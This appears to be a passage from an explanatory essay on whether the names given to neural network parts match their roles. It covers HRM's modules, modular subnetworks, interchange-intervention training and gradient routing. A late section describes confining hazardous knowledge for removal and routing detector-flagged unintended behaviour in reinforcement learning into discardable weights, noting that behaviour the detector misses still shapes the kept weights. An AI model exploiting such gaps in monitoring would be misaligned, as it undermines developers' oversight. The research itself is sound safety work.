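The rate *a* is 1 for the fastest entries, which copy the latest output, and 1/49 for the slowest, which move about 2% of the way toward it each time. The output layer reads only the slower half of the entries.

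| Single-state version | New Sudokus solved |
| --- | --- |
| Every entry copies the latest output | 55.0% |
| Every entry has a rate of 1/7 | 81.9% |
| Rates from 1 to 1/49, all entries read | 86.9% |
| Rates from 1 to 1/49, slower half read | 91.2% |

TRM solved 88.3% at its best point in training but only 77.3% by the end. A single state can therefore outperform two if part of it changes slowly. The results also count against Jolicoeur-Martineau's explanation that one state has too little capacity for both the answer and the working. A network without enough capacity should also have done poorly on its training puzzles, but this one solved nearly all of them. The evidence for regularisation is indirect, though, because averaging also gives the network a memory of its earlier outputs and makes its updates steadier, and either could help on its own.

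The findings about one and two states are more consistent when we sort the experiments by how many updates the gradient passed through during training. HRM's one-step gradient passes through only the last update of each module, while TRM's passes through a whole cycle of seven updates.

| Feedback reaches | Two states | One state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the last updates | HRM 55.0%; TRM with this restriction 56.5% | Rodrigues and Kang 51.4% |
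| Seven updates | TRM 87.4% | Jolicoeur-Martineau 71.9%; Glass and colleagues 55.0% |

The number of states makes little difference in the top row, but the second state adds at least 15 points in the bottom row. HRM may therefore have had a useful slow state that its training could not make use of. Between the two rows, the two-state networks got much better while the single-state networks got little or no worse, so matching the two-state model required a higher score in the bottom row.

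This comparison draws on different studies, so it is suggestive at best. HRM has about five times as many weights as the Sudoku version of TRM, and the teams used different settings. Someone could test the idea with fairly little compute by training a single-state TRM with the one-step gradient, the combination missing from Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments.

The results also depend on when the networks are tested. The single-state transformer in Rodrigues and Kang's study solved 51.4% of Sudokus after four rounds of training but only 25.4% after six. A similar network fell from 48.4% to 9.6% over the same two rounds. The researchers used the test puzzles to pick the best version of each network, then compared it with the one HRM model that its designers had released. If they had stopped two rounds later, they would have reported that a single state is far worse. The networks' late decline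 looks like the overfitting that Glass and colleagues describe, so the two papers agree more than their summaries suggest.

The advantage may also be mostly limited to Sudoku. On mazes, the best results for the single state with mixed rates and for TRM were nearly equal, at 94.2% and 94.5%. On ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize measured a gap of only about 5 points between HRM and an untuned transformer.

### What is left of the names

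"Slow" is the best-supported name, partly because it implies so little. The program updates the high-level state half as often as the low-level one, and training can't change that. Glass and colleagues give a plausible reason for wanting such a state, which is that it limits overfitting. Wang and colleagues borrow the phrase "thinking, fast and slow" for the model's ability to stop early or continue, and readers could easily connect it with the slow module too. But nothing in these experiments links that module's slower updates to deliberate thought.

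"Hierarchical" is a fair description of the nested loops. It also suggests that the upper part directs the lower one, and Wang and colleagues write that the high-level module "directs the overall problem-solving strategy". In Sudoku, the low-level module does depend on the high-level state, since the network followed another puzzle's state in spite of its own clues. But any module would depend in this way on wherever the answer so far is stored. In mazes, the dependence runs largely in the other direction, and the low-level module's output soon overwrites the high-level state.

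The name "planner" has hardly any support. A plan should contain something about what to do next that the answer so far does not. To test this, researchers could look for two moments when HRM's provisional grids are the same but its next changes differ, swap the high-level states, and see whether the next changes swap too. None of these studies did this, although Rodrigues and Kang call the high-level state a "dynamic plan" in the caption to their Sudoku results. The results of their swaps fit the name "current answer" much better, at least in Sudoku. An engineer who replaced the high-level state there, hoping that HRM would try another approach to the same puzzle, would get most of the answer to a different puzzle.

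## Designing and training a part to keep its role

HRM's designers gave two identical modules different positions and update speeds, then let training on an end-task loss determine what each would do. Designers who want a part to match its label can also limit the information that reaches it, or change training to favour the intended role. Researchers have tried both in networks where they could check afterwards whether the part had taken on the role.

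### Two subnetworks and one bit

A network has *structural modularity* if its connections are dense within parts and sparse between them. It has *functional modularity* if the parts do different jobs. Structural modularity is easy to see in a wiring diagram, and people tend to infer functional modularity from it. Béna and Goodman (2021) tested that inference in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*.

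The network had two subnetworks of 100 units, and each received a picture of a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one subnetwork's digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the other's if not. Each subnetwork needs only one bit of information about the other's digit, which is whether it is odd or even. The task therefore suits a clean division of labour in which each subnetwork identifies its own digit.

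Béna and Goodman varied *p*, the fraction of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction that the network could use. A common measure of structural modularity, *Q*, compares the share of connections that lie within parts with the share that random wiring would give. For this network,

*Q* = ½ × (1 − *p*) / (1 + *p*).

It is 0 when every cross-connection is present and almost 0.5 when only one remains in each direction.

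They then measured specialization in three ways. The first was a kind of probe. They froze the trained network, retrained only its last layer to name one of the digits from a single subnetwork, and recorded the accuracy. A last layer that received all 100 units could learn to do this well even from a random, untrained subnetwork, so they first squeezed the signal through five units. The second measure searched for the 5% of the network's weights that were best at naming a given digit and counted how many lay in each subnetwork. For the third, they kept one digit the same, changed the other, and measured how similar the subnetwork's activity remained. Each method gives one score for a subnetwork's own digit and another for its neighbour's, which combine into

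specialization = (own − other) / (own + other).

A result of 1 means that the subnetwork deals only with its own digit, and 0 means that it favours neither.

By the first and third measures, specialization began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections remained (*Q* above 0.49). By the weight measure, it rose earlier but stayed low until only about 11% remained. At a *Q* of 0.35, with about 18% of the cross-connections remaining, the network showed little or no specialization. Its wiring diagram would still have shown two distinct clusters, each connected to its own picture, and most people would have accepted the labels "left-digit reader" and "right-digit reader".

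The threshold is less surprising given that even 1% of the connections leaves 100 in each direction, far more than the subnetworks need to pass each other a single bit. Béna and Goodman accept that the threshold might be different for a task that needs more communication.

### What wiring can settle

In a later version of the work, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) used subnetworks of only 25 units and replaced the weight search with an ablation test. Specialization was again weak even when *Q* was above 0.4. It increased when resources were scarce and when each subnetwork had its own input. When both subnetworks received both digits, they specialized mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits. Specialization fell when the two digits were often the same, because one digit then gave a good deal of information about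 the other.

Specialization also changed over the several steps for which these subnetworks run. It dropped as soon as they began to communicate over many connections. When one digit appeared before the other, the subnetwork still waiting for its digit started to specialize in the one already present. A name like "left-digit reader" could therefore be accurate at the first step and wrong by the third.

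Some designs gave each subnetwork its own output and used the more confident answer. One subnetwork then often made all the decisions while the other supplied it with context. Béna and Goodman point out that this is arguably a division of labour too, but their measures would not detect it because they only test for specialisation in separate digits.

Wiring limits what a part can compute, because a part cannot use information that never reaches it, whatever the loss rewards. Before the subnetworks first communicate, the left one has no information about the right digit except what can be inferred from the left digit. Rounding concept scores to 0 or 1 relies on the same principle. But a missing connection only rules out some roles, without determining which of the remaining ones the part takes. A subnetwork that receives only the left picture might compute which digit it shows, only whether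 the digit is odd, or how thick the pen strokes are.

### Leaving training to divide the work

In Béna and Goodman's task, a network could do well without dividing the work as intended. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied tasks where the intended division improved performance. In the simplest version, each example contained two values, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the number of a rule, *c*. The rule determined how to combine the values:

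*y* = α_c *x*₁ + β_c *x*₂

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. Each modular network had as many modules as its task had rules, so the ideal was one module per rule. In some networks, they assigned each module to a rule by hand. In others, a router chose the modules using only the rule number, or each module used the whole input to set its own share of the answer. They also trained networks with a single large module for comparison.

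The hand-assigned networks most often performed best, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. The networks that had to learn the assignment beat the single large module only slightly. Some of their modules were hardly ever active while others covered two rules, and both problems got worse as the number of rules grew. They occurred even when the router received only the rule number, which was exactly the information it needed.

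Here, training usually failed to produce the intended division, even though the design allowed it and it gave a lower loss. A shortage of data can't be the reason, because every training step used new examples. This failure differs from the one in the lamp panel, where the intended counter and the recoded one had the same loss.

Networks can also divide work that a designer would expect one part to do. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to calculate *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. They then searched for the smallest set of weights that could still do one of the sums. When they removed the set for the first sum from a recurrent network, its accuracy on that sum fell to 2%, but it still got the second sum right every time. The network had learned addition separately in two places, so neither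 part was its only adder. When another network had to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared many weights near the input and output. So the division depended more on which inputs and outputs the network used than on which operation it performed.

### Rewarding specialization in the loss

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) split a layer of an image classifier into four modules and, for each image, kept only the most active one. To encourage specialization, they added two terms to the loss that reward a clear winner for each image and equal use of the modules overall. Neither term uses the image's class, so the modules' specialities emerge during training.

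The classifier's accuracy was 57.8%, versus 58.8% for an ordinary network. Judged by activity, its modules had specialized. Knowing which module won gave about 18 times as much information about an image's class as knowing which block of units was most active in the ordinary network. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance.

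Rossigneux and Haroun then checked this by ablation in networks with competition in two layers. They listed the classes that each module mostly handled, removed the module, and measured the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Layer | Network | Module's own classes | Other classes | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second | With competition | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Second | Ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
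| Third | With competition | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Third | Ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second layer, ablating a module hurt its own classes more than the others by almost the same amount with and without competition, despite the large change in activity. The ratio of the damage improved somewhat with competition, from one and a half to two. The gain was much clearer in the third layer. Each network in the table comes from one training run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. The second-layer result is still a good reason to run the ablation before naming a module "dogs".

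### Predicting the answer after a swap

An ablation shows that the network needs a part, but a state swap can test what the part supplies. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and its designers think it calculates (*a* + *b*) + *c*, with one part labelled "*a* + *b*". We run it on 4, 5 and 6 and save that part's state. Then we run it on 1, 2 and 3, but put the saved state in place of the part's own. If the label is right, the part now supplies 9 instead of 3, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. Other roles lead to other answers:

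| What the part supplies | Answer after the swap |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| Only *a* | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| *a* + *b* | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| The whole sum | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |

An answer of 6 would show bypass, and 15 would show absorption. If the answer is 12, the part might be passing on *a* and *b* separately for a later layer to add, or sending a recoded sum, as in the lamp panel. We could test the first possibility by comparing the part's states for 1 + 8 and 4 + 5, which should be identical if it holds only the sum.

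Researchers call this kind of swap an *interchange intervention*. They write down the algorithm that the labels imply, make the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, and compare the answers. If *x* is the input to the current run and *x*′ is the input that supplies the saved state, the labels require that

network(*x*, with the part's state from *x*′) = algorithm(*x*, with the variable's value from *x*′).

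If this is true for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. The claim always depends on which part of the network is mapped to which variable in the algorithm.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, show with a tiny network how a part can fail this test even though every ordinary answer is right. The network receives two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and must answer yes only if both are true. One unit is supposed to carry the first input and another the second, but each also picks up a little of the wrong one:

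unit 1 = 0.45 × first + 0.05 × second

unit 2 = 0.05 × first + 0.50 × second

The network outputs yes if the two units add up to more than 1. They add up to 1.05 when both inputs are true and to at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is right for all four combinations of inputs.

If unit 1's value comes from a run where only the first input is true (0.45) and unit 2's from a run where only the second is (0.50), both units carry "true", so the network should output yes. But the total is 0.95, so it outputs no. The total normally exceeds 1 only because of leakage between the units. Of the 32 possible swaps, 6 give the wrong answer, so the network's *interchange intervention accuracy* is 81.25%. Testing on more ordinary inputs could not have exposed the problem, because there were none left to test.

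### Training on swaps

Geiger and colleagues' remedy is to use the swaps as training examples. In *interchange intervention training*, the network runs with a swapped state, and the loss compares its answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap. If this loss reaches zero on all pairs of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. After a single update, which mainly raised 0.45 to about 0.50 and 0.50 to about 0.55, the tiny network gave the right answer on all 32 swaps. The two 0.05s remained, but they no longer affected any answer.

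A harder task used pictures of four handwritten digits arranged in a square. The top-left digit told the network which of the other three to name. The intended algorithm reads each digit separately and then looks up the right one, so Geiger and colleagues wanted each quarter of an early layer to represent the digit in the matching quarter of the picture. The training pictures left out some digits in some positions, such as 1, 2 and 3 in the top right. The test pictures included these missing cases.

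| Training | Correct answers on new pictures | Correct answers after swaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers only | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Plus supervision of each quarter | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Plus rearranged pictures | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Plus swaps | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Plus swaps and supervision | 96.0% | 96.6% |

Supervising the quarters' outputs made no difference on its own. It ensures that each quarter contains its digit but doesn't make the later layers use that digit as intended. Similarly, a successful probe shows that information is present but not that it has a causal role.

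The swaps worked well partly for reasons other than giving the quarters a clear role. Geiger and colleagues also moved states between positions, so the later layers received a state for a 3 in the top right even though no training picture had a 3 there. When they allowed swaps only between matching positions, the network got 0.1% of the new pictures right. Rearranging the pictures, with no internal swaps, achieved most of the same improvement.

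Another of their tasks shows more clearly that a model can give good answers without its part having a well-defined role. A language model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Training on extra sentences made its answers almost perfectly accurate, but its accuracy after swaps was very low. Training on swaps brought both accuracies close to 100%.

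The method requires an algorithm for the task, and nobody has one for most of what language models do. The network's layout also has to suit the mapping. In the four-digit task, each quarter of the layer had to lie directly above the matching quarter of the picture, and layers closer to the output didn't work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method to forecast blood sugar in people with diabetes and notes that different mappings can give different results.

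### Parts that nobody assigned a role

Interchange training swaps only the parts that have an assigned role, so it doesn't prevent the other parts from affecting the output. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with three parts, only one of which should be used to calculate 3*x* + 2. Suppose the intended part sends 3*x*, a second part sends *x* and a third sends −*x*. The last two cancel out, so the network gives the right answer and passes every swap of the intended part. But if someone ablates the second part, believing it to be idle, the answers will be wrong.

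Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for parts outside the intended circuit that affect the answer. Training also swaps the state of one of these parts, and the loss rises if the answer changes. They compared this method with ordinary interchange training on 16 small transformers, each trained to carry out a known algorithm. Both methods produced networks that passed every swap of the intended parts. Some of the other parts still had large effects on the answer after ordinary training, and the penalty mostly removed these effects.

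The rest of the network can still depend on a part outside the intended circuit, because a part that sends the same value for every input avoids the penalty. This may explain why replacing the outside parts' outputs with their averages had no effect, but setting them to zero (zero ablation) did. Gupta and colleagues concede that the networks may not follow their intended circuits exactly, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

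These networks are useful for testing methods that search for circuits, because their circuits are known in advance. Two such methods, Automatic Circuit Discovery and Subnetwork Probing, had looked about equally good on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, but Automatic Circuit Discovery clearly did better on Gupta and colleagues' networks. Each of these networks is very small and carries out only one algorithm, however, so the ranking may not hold for large language models.

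### Controlling which examples change a part

*Gradient routing* needs only labels for the training examples, not an algorithm. It restricts which weights each example can change. In its simplest form, the update is

new weight = old weight − step size × *m* × gradient,

where *m* is 1 if the current example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. The network still calculates its answers in the usual way.

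Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, first tried this on a network that compresses a picture of a digit into 32 numbers and then redraws it. During training, pictures of 0 to 4 could change the encoder only through the first 16 numbers, and pictures of 5 to 9 only through the last 16. An extra penalty discouraged the network from using numbers it didn't need. Cloud and colleagues then trained a separate decoder on each half. The decoder given only the last 16 numbers could redraw 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every 0 to 4. This is a demanding test because a network trained on only one of these groups can normally encode the other well too.

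Researchers routed the word "California" to a single number in a language model's internal state. After training, that number was also strongly associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those words. They had labeled the number "California", but "western and southern places" would have described it more accurately.

Such spreading is useful when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to confine everything about forests to extra units that they later deleted. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this method removed more of the model's ability on forest stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training. They explain that the extra units learn about forests from the labelled stories and then help with the unlabelled ones, so the rest of the model is under less pressure to learn the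 same thing. They call this "absorption", though the word is also used for one component taking over another's function. Consistent with their explanation, a rival method that kept the extra units inactive on unlabelled stories failed in this setting. When every forest story had a label, leaving them out of training was the most robust method.

Cloud and colleagues also tested the approach on an agent that moved around a small grid, with one module for reaching diamonds and another for reaching ghosts. Each module learned from episodes in which the agent reached that module's target, but the researchers could identify the target only in some episodes. When the agent used just the diamond module, it moved towards diamonds, even if the target had been identified in only 1% of episodes.

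### Damage beyond the named ability

The drawbacks were clearest in a model with 700 million weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Calling the region "virology" at that point would have been misleading, because the model depended on it for much more than virology.

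Cloud and colleagues then trained the damaged model briefly on ordinary text, followed by two virology examples to see how easily the ability returned. Afterward, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The remaining deficit was therefore specific to virology, but because the loss was measured after retraining, it doesn't show the direct effect of removing the region. They also found that the method was sensitive to the choice of examples, region and masking strength.

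Later versions prepare the model for the deletion. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) sets the removable weights to zero whenever the model trains on ordinary text, so the model learns to work without them. It also calculates all the updates normally and then discards any updates to weights that the example is not allowed to change. Cloud and colleagues had instead blocked the training signal on its way back through the network, which disrupted the updates of other weights and still let some of the restricted text change weights outside the removable region.

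In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module for each restricted subject to a large core that is always active. Text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the core. During some of the training on general text, they switch on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it. Operators can later remove modules for some users and keep them for others.

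Roland and colleagues measure the result by a *compute ratio*, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would be needed to reach the same loss. In a test on children's stories, removing modules gave results close to those of separate models that had never trained on the restricted topics:

| | Ordinary model | Separate filtered models | Modules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General stories | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
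| Topics kept | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| "A Deadline or Time Limit", removed | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The last row matters for the modules' names. Without the deadline module, the model still predicted deadline stories as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A model that had never trained on such stories did slightly better, so this isn't mainly a failure of the method. Writing about a deadline mostly takes ordinary English and knowledge of how stories go. The module contained what was specific to the topic, so "deadline stories" describes its training examples more accurately than its ability.

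General performance fell somewhat, and it fell further when the researchers used up to 20 topics, with a ratio of around 0.88 on general stories. Roland and colleagues also tested subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, and models with up to 5 billion weights. They report that removing a module still resembled filtering the data, and that the ability was harder to restore than after methods that try to erase it from a finished model. They tested this with 512 passages on the removed subject, and they expect that someone with much more data could recover part of the ability.

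Two methods from October 2026 apply the idea elsewhere. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses it in mixture-of-experts models, where experts are not ordinarily assigned subjects. Training on hazardous text updates only certain experts and the routers, and general text never passes through those experts. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) gives a model two sets of extra weights, one that developers will keep and one they will discard. When a detector flags unintended behaviour during reinforcement learning, the update goes only to the second set, at double strength to keep the total pressure on the model the same. The label on those weights therefore depends partly on the detector, because behaviour it misses can also change the weights that developers mean to keep.

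### Whether any network can match any algorithm

In the swap experiments so far, researchers decided in advance which part should stand for which variable. In a finished network they may have to search for the mapping, because a variable can be spread over many units. This search needs limits. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the mapping can take any form, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different internal states, and that the later layers can produce each possible answer from some state.

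A network with random weights might receive three numbers and turn each set of three into a different, meaningless list of internal values. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then identify the input from its list. To swap "*a* + *b*" from a run on 4, 5 and 6 into a run on 1, 2 and 3, the mapping identifies both inputs, computes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and selects a list from which the later layers happen to produce 12. Every swap gives the right answer, but the mapping has done all the adding. Sutter and colleagues achieved this with untrained language models. Their mappings got every swap right on sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the drink, even though the models could not complete those sentences.

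Researchers can respond by restricting the mapping, and most allow only linear ones, such as rotating the state into new coordinates, which are too simple to act as a lookup table. Claims about a designer's label are usually restricted even further, because the designer has already marked off the part. For example, swapping the whole part labelled "*a* + *b*" requires no search for a mapping.

But tightly restricting the mapping can hide a real role. If the lamp counter sent its numbers in a scrambled order, a linear mapping might not recover the count, even though the reader depends on it. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't specify how complicated a mapping may be, so researchers have to assume something about how networks store information and defend that assumption separately.

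Researchers can also test the mapping on new inputs. A mapping fitted to the numbers 0 to 5 should fail on 6 to 9 unless it has captured something more general. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) similarly connects the question of what a system computes with generalization and prediction. Passing this test isn't conclusive, because a flexible mapping might itself learn to add. A useful control is to fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained network and see whether it does just as well.

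Even when the mapping is fixed, testing it on new inputs can change the conclusion. In the four-digit task, the network that Geiger and colleagues trained only on final answers gave the right answer after 88.8% of swaps between training pictures, but after 20.6% of swaps between new pictures. The first result alone would normally be good evidence that each quarter of the layer carried its own digit.
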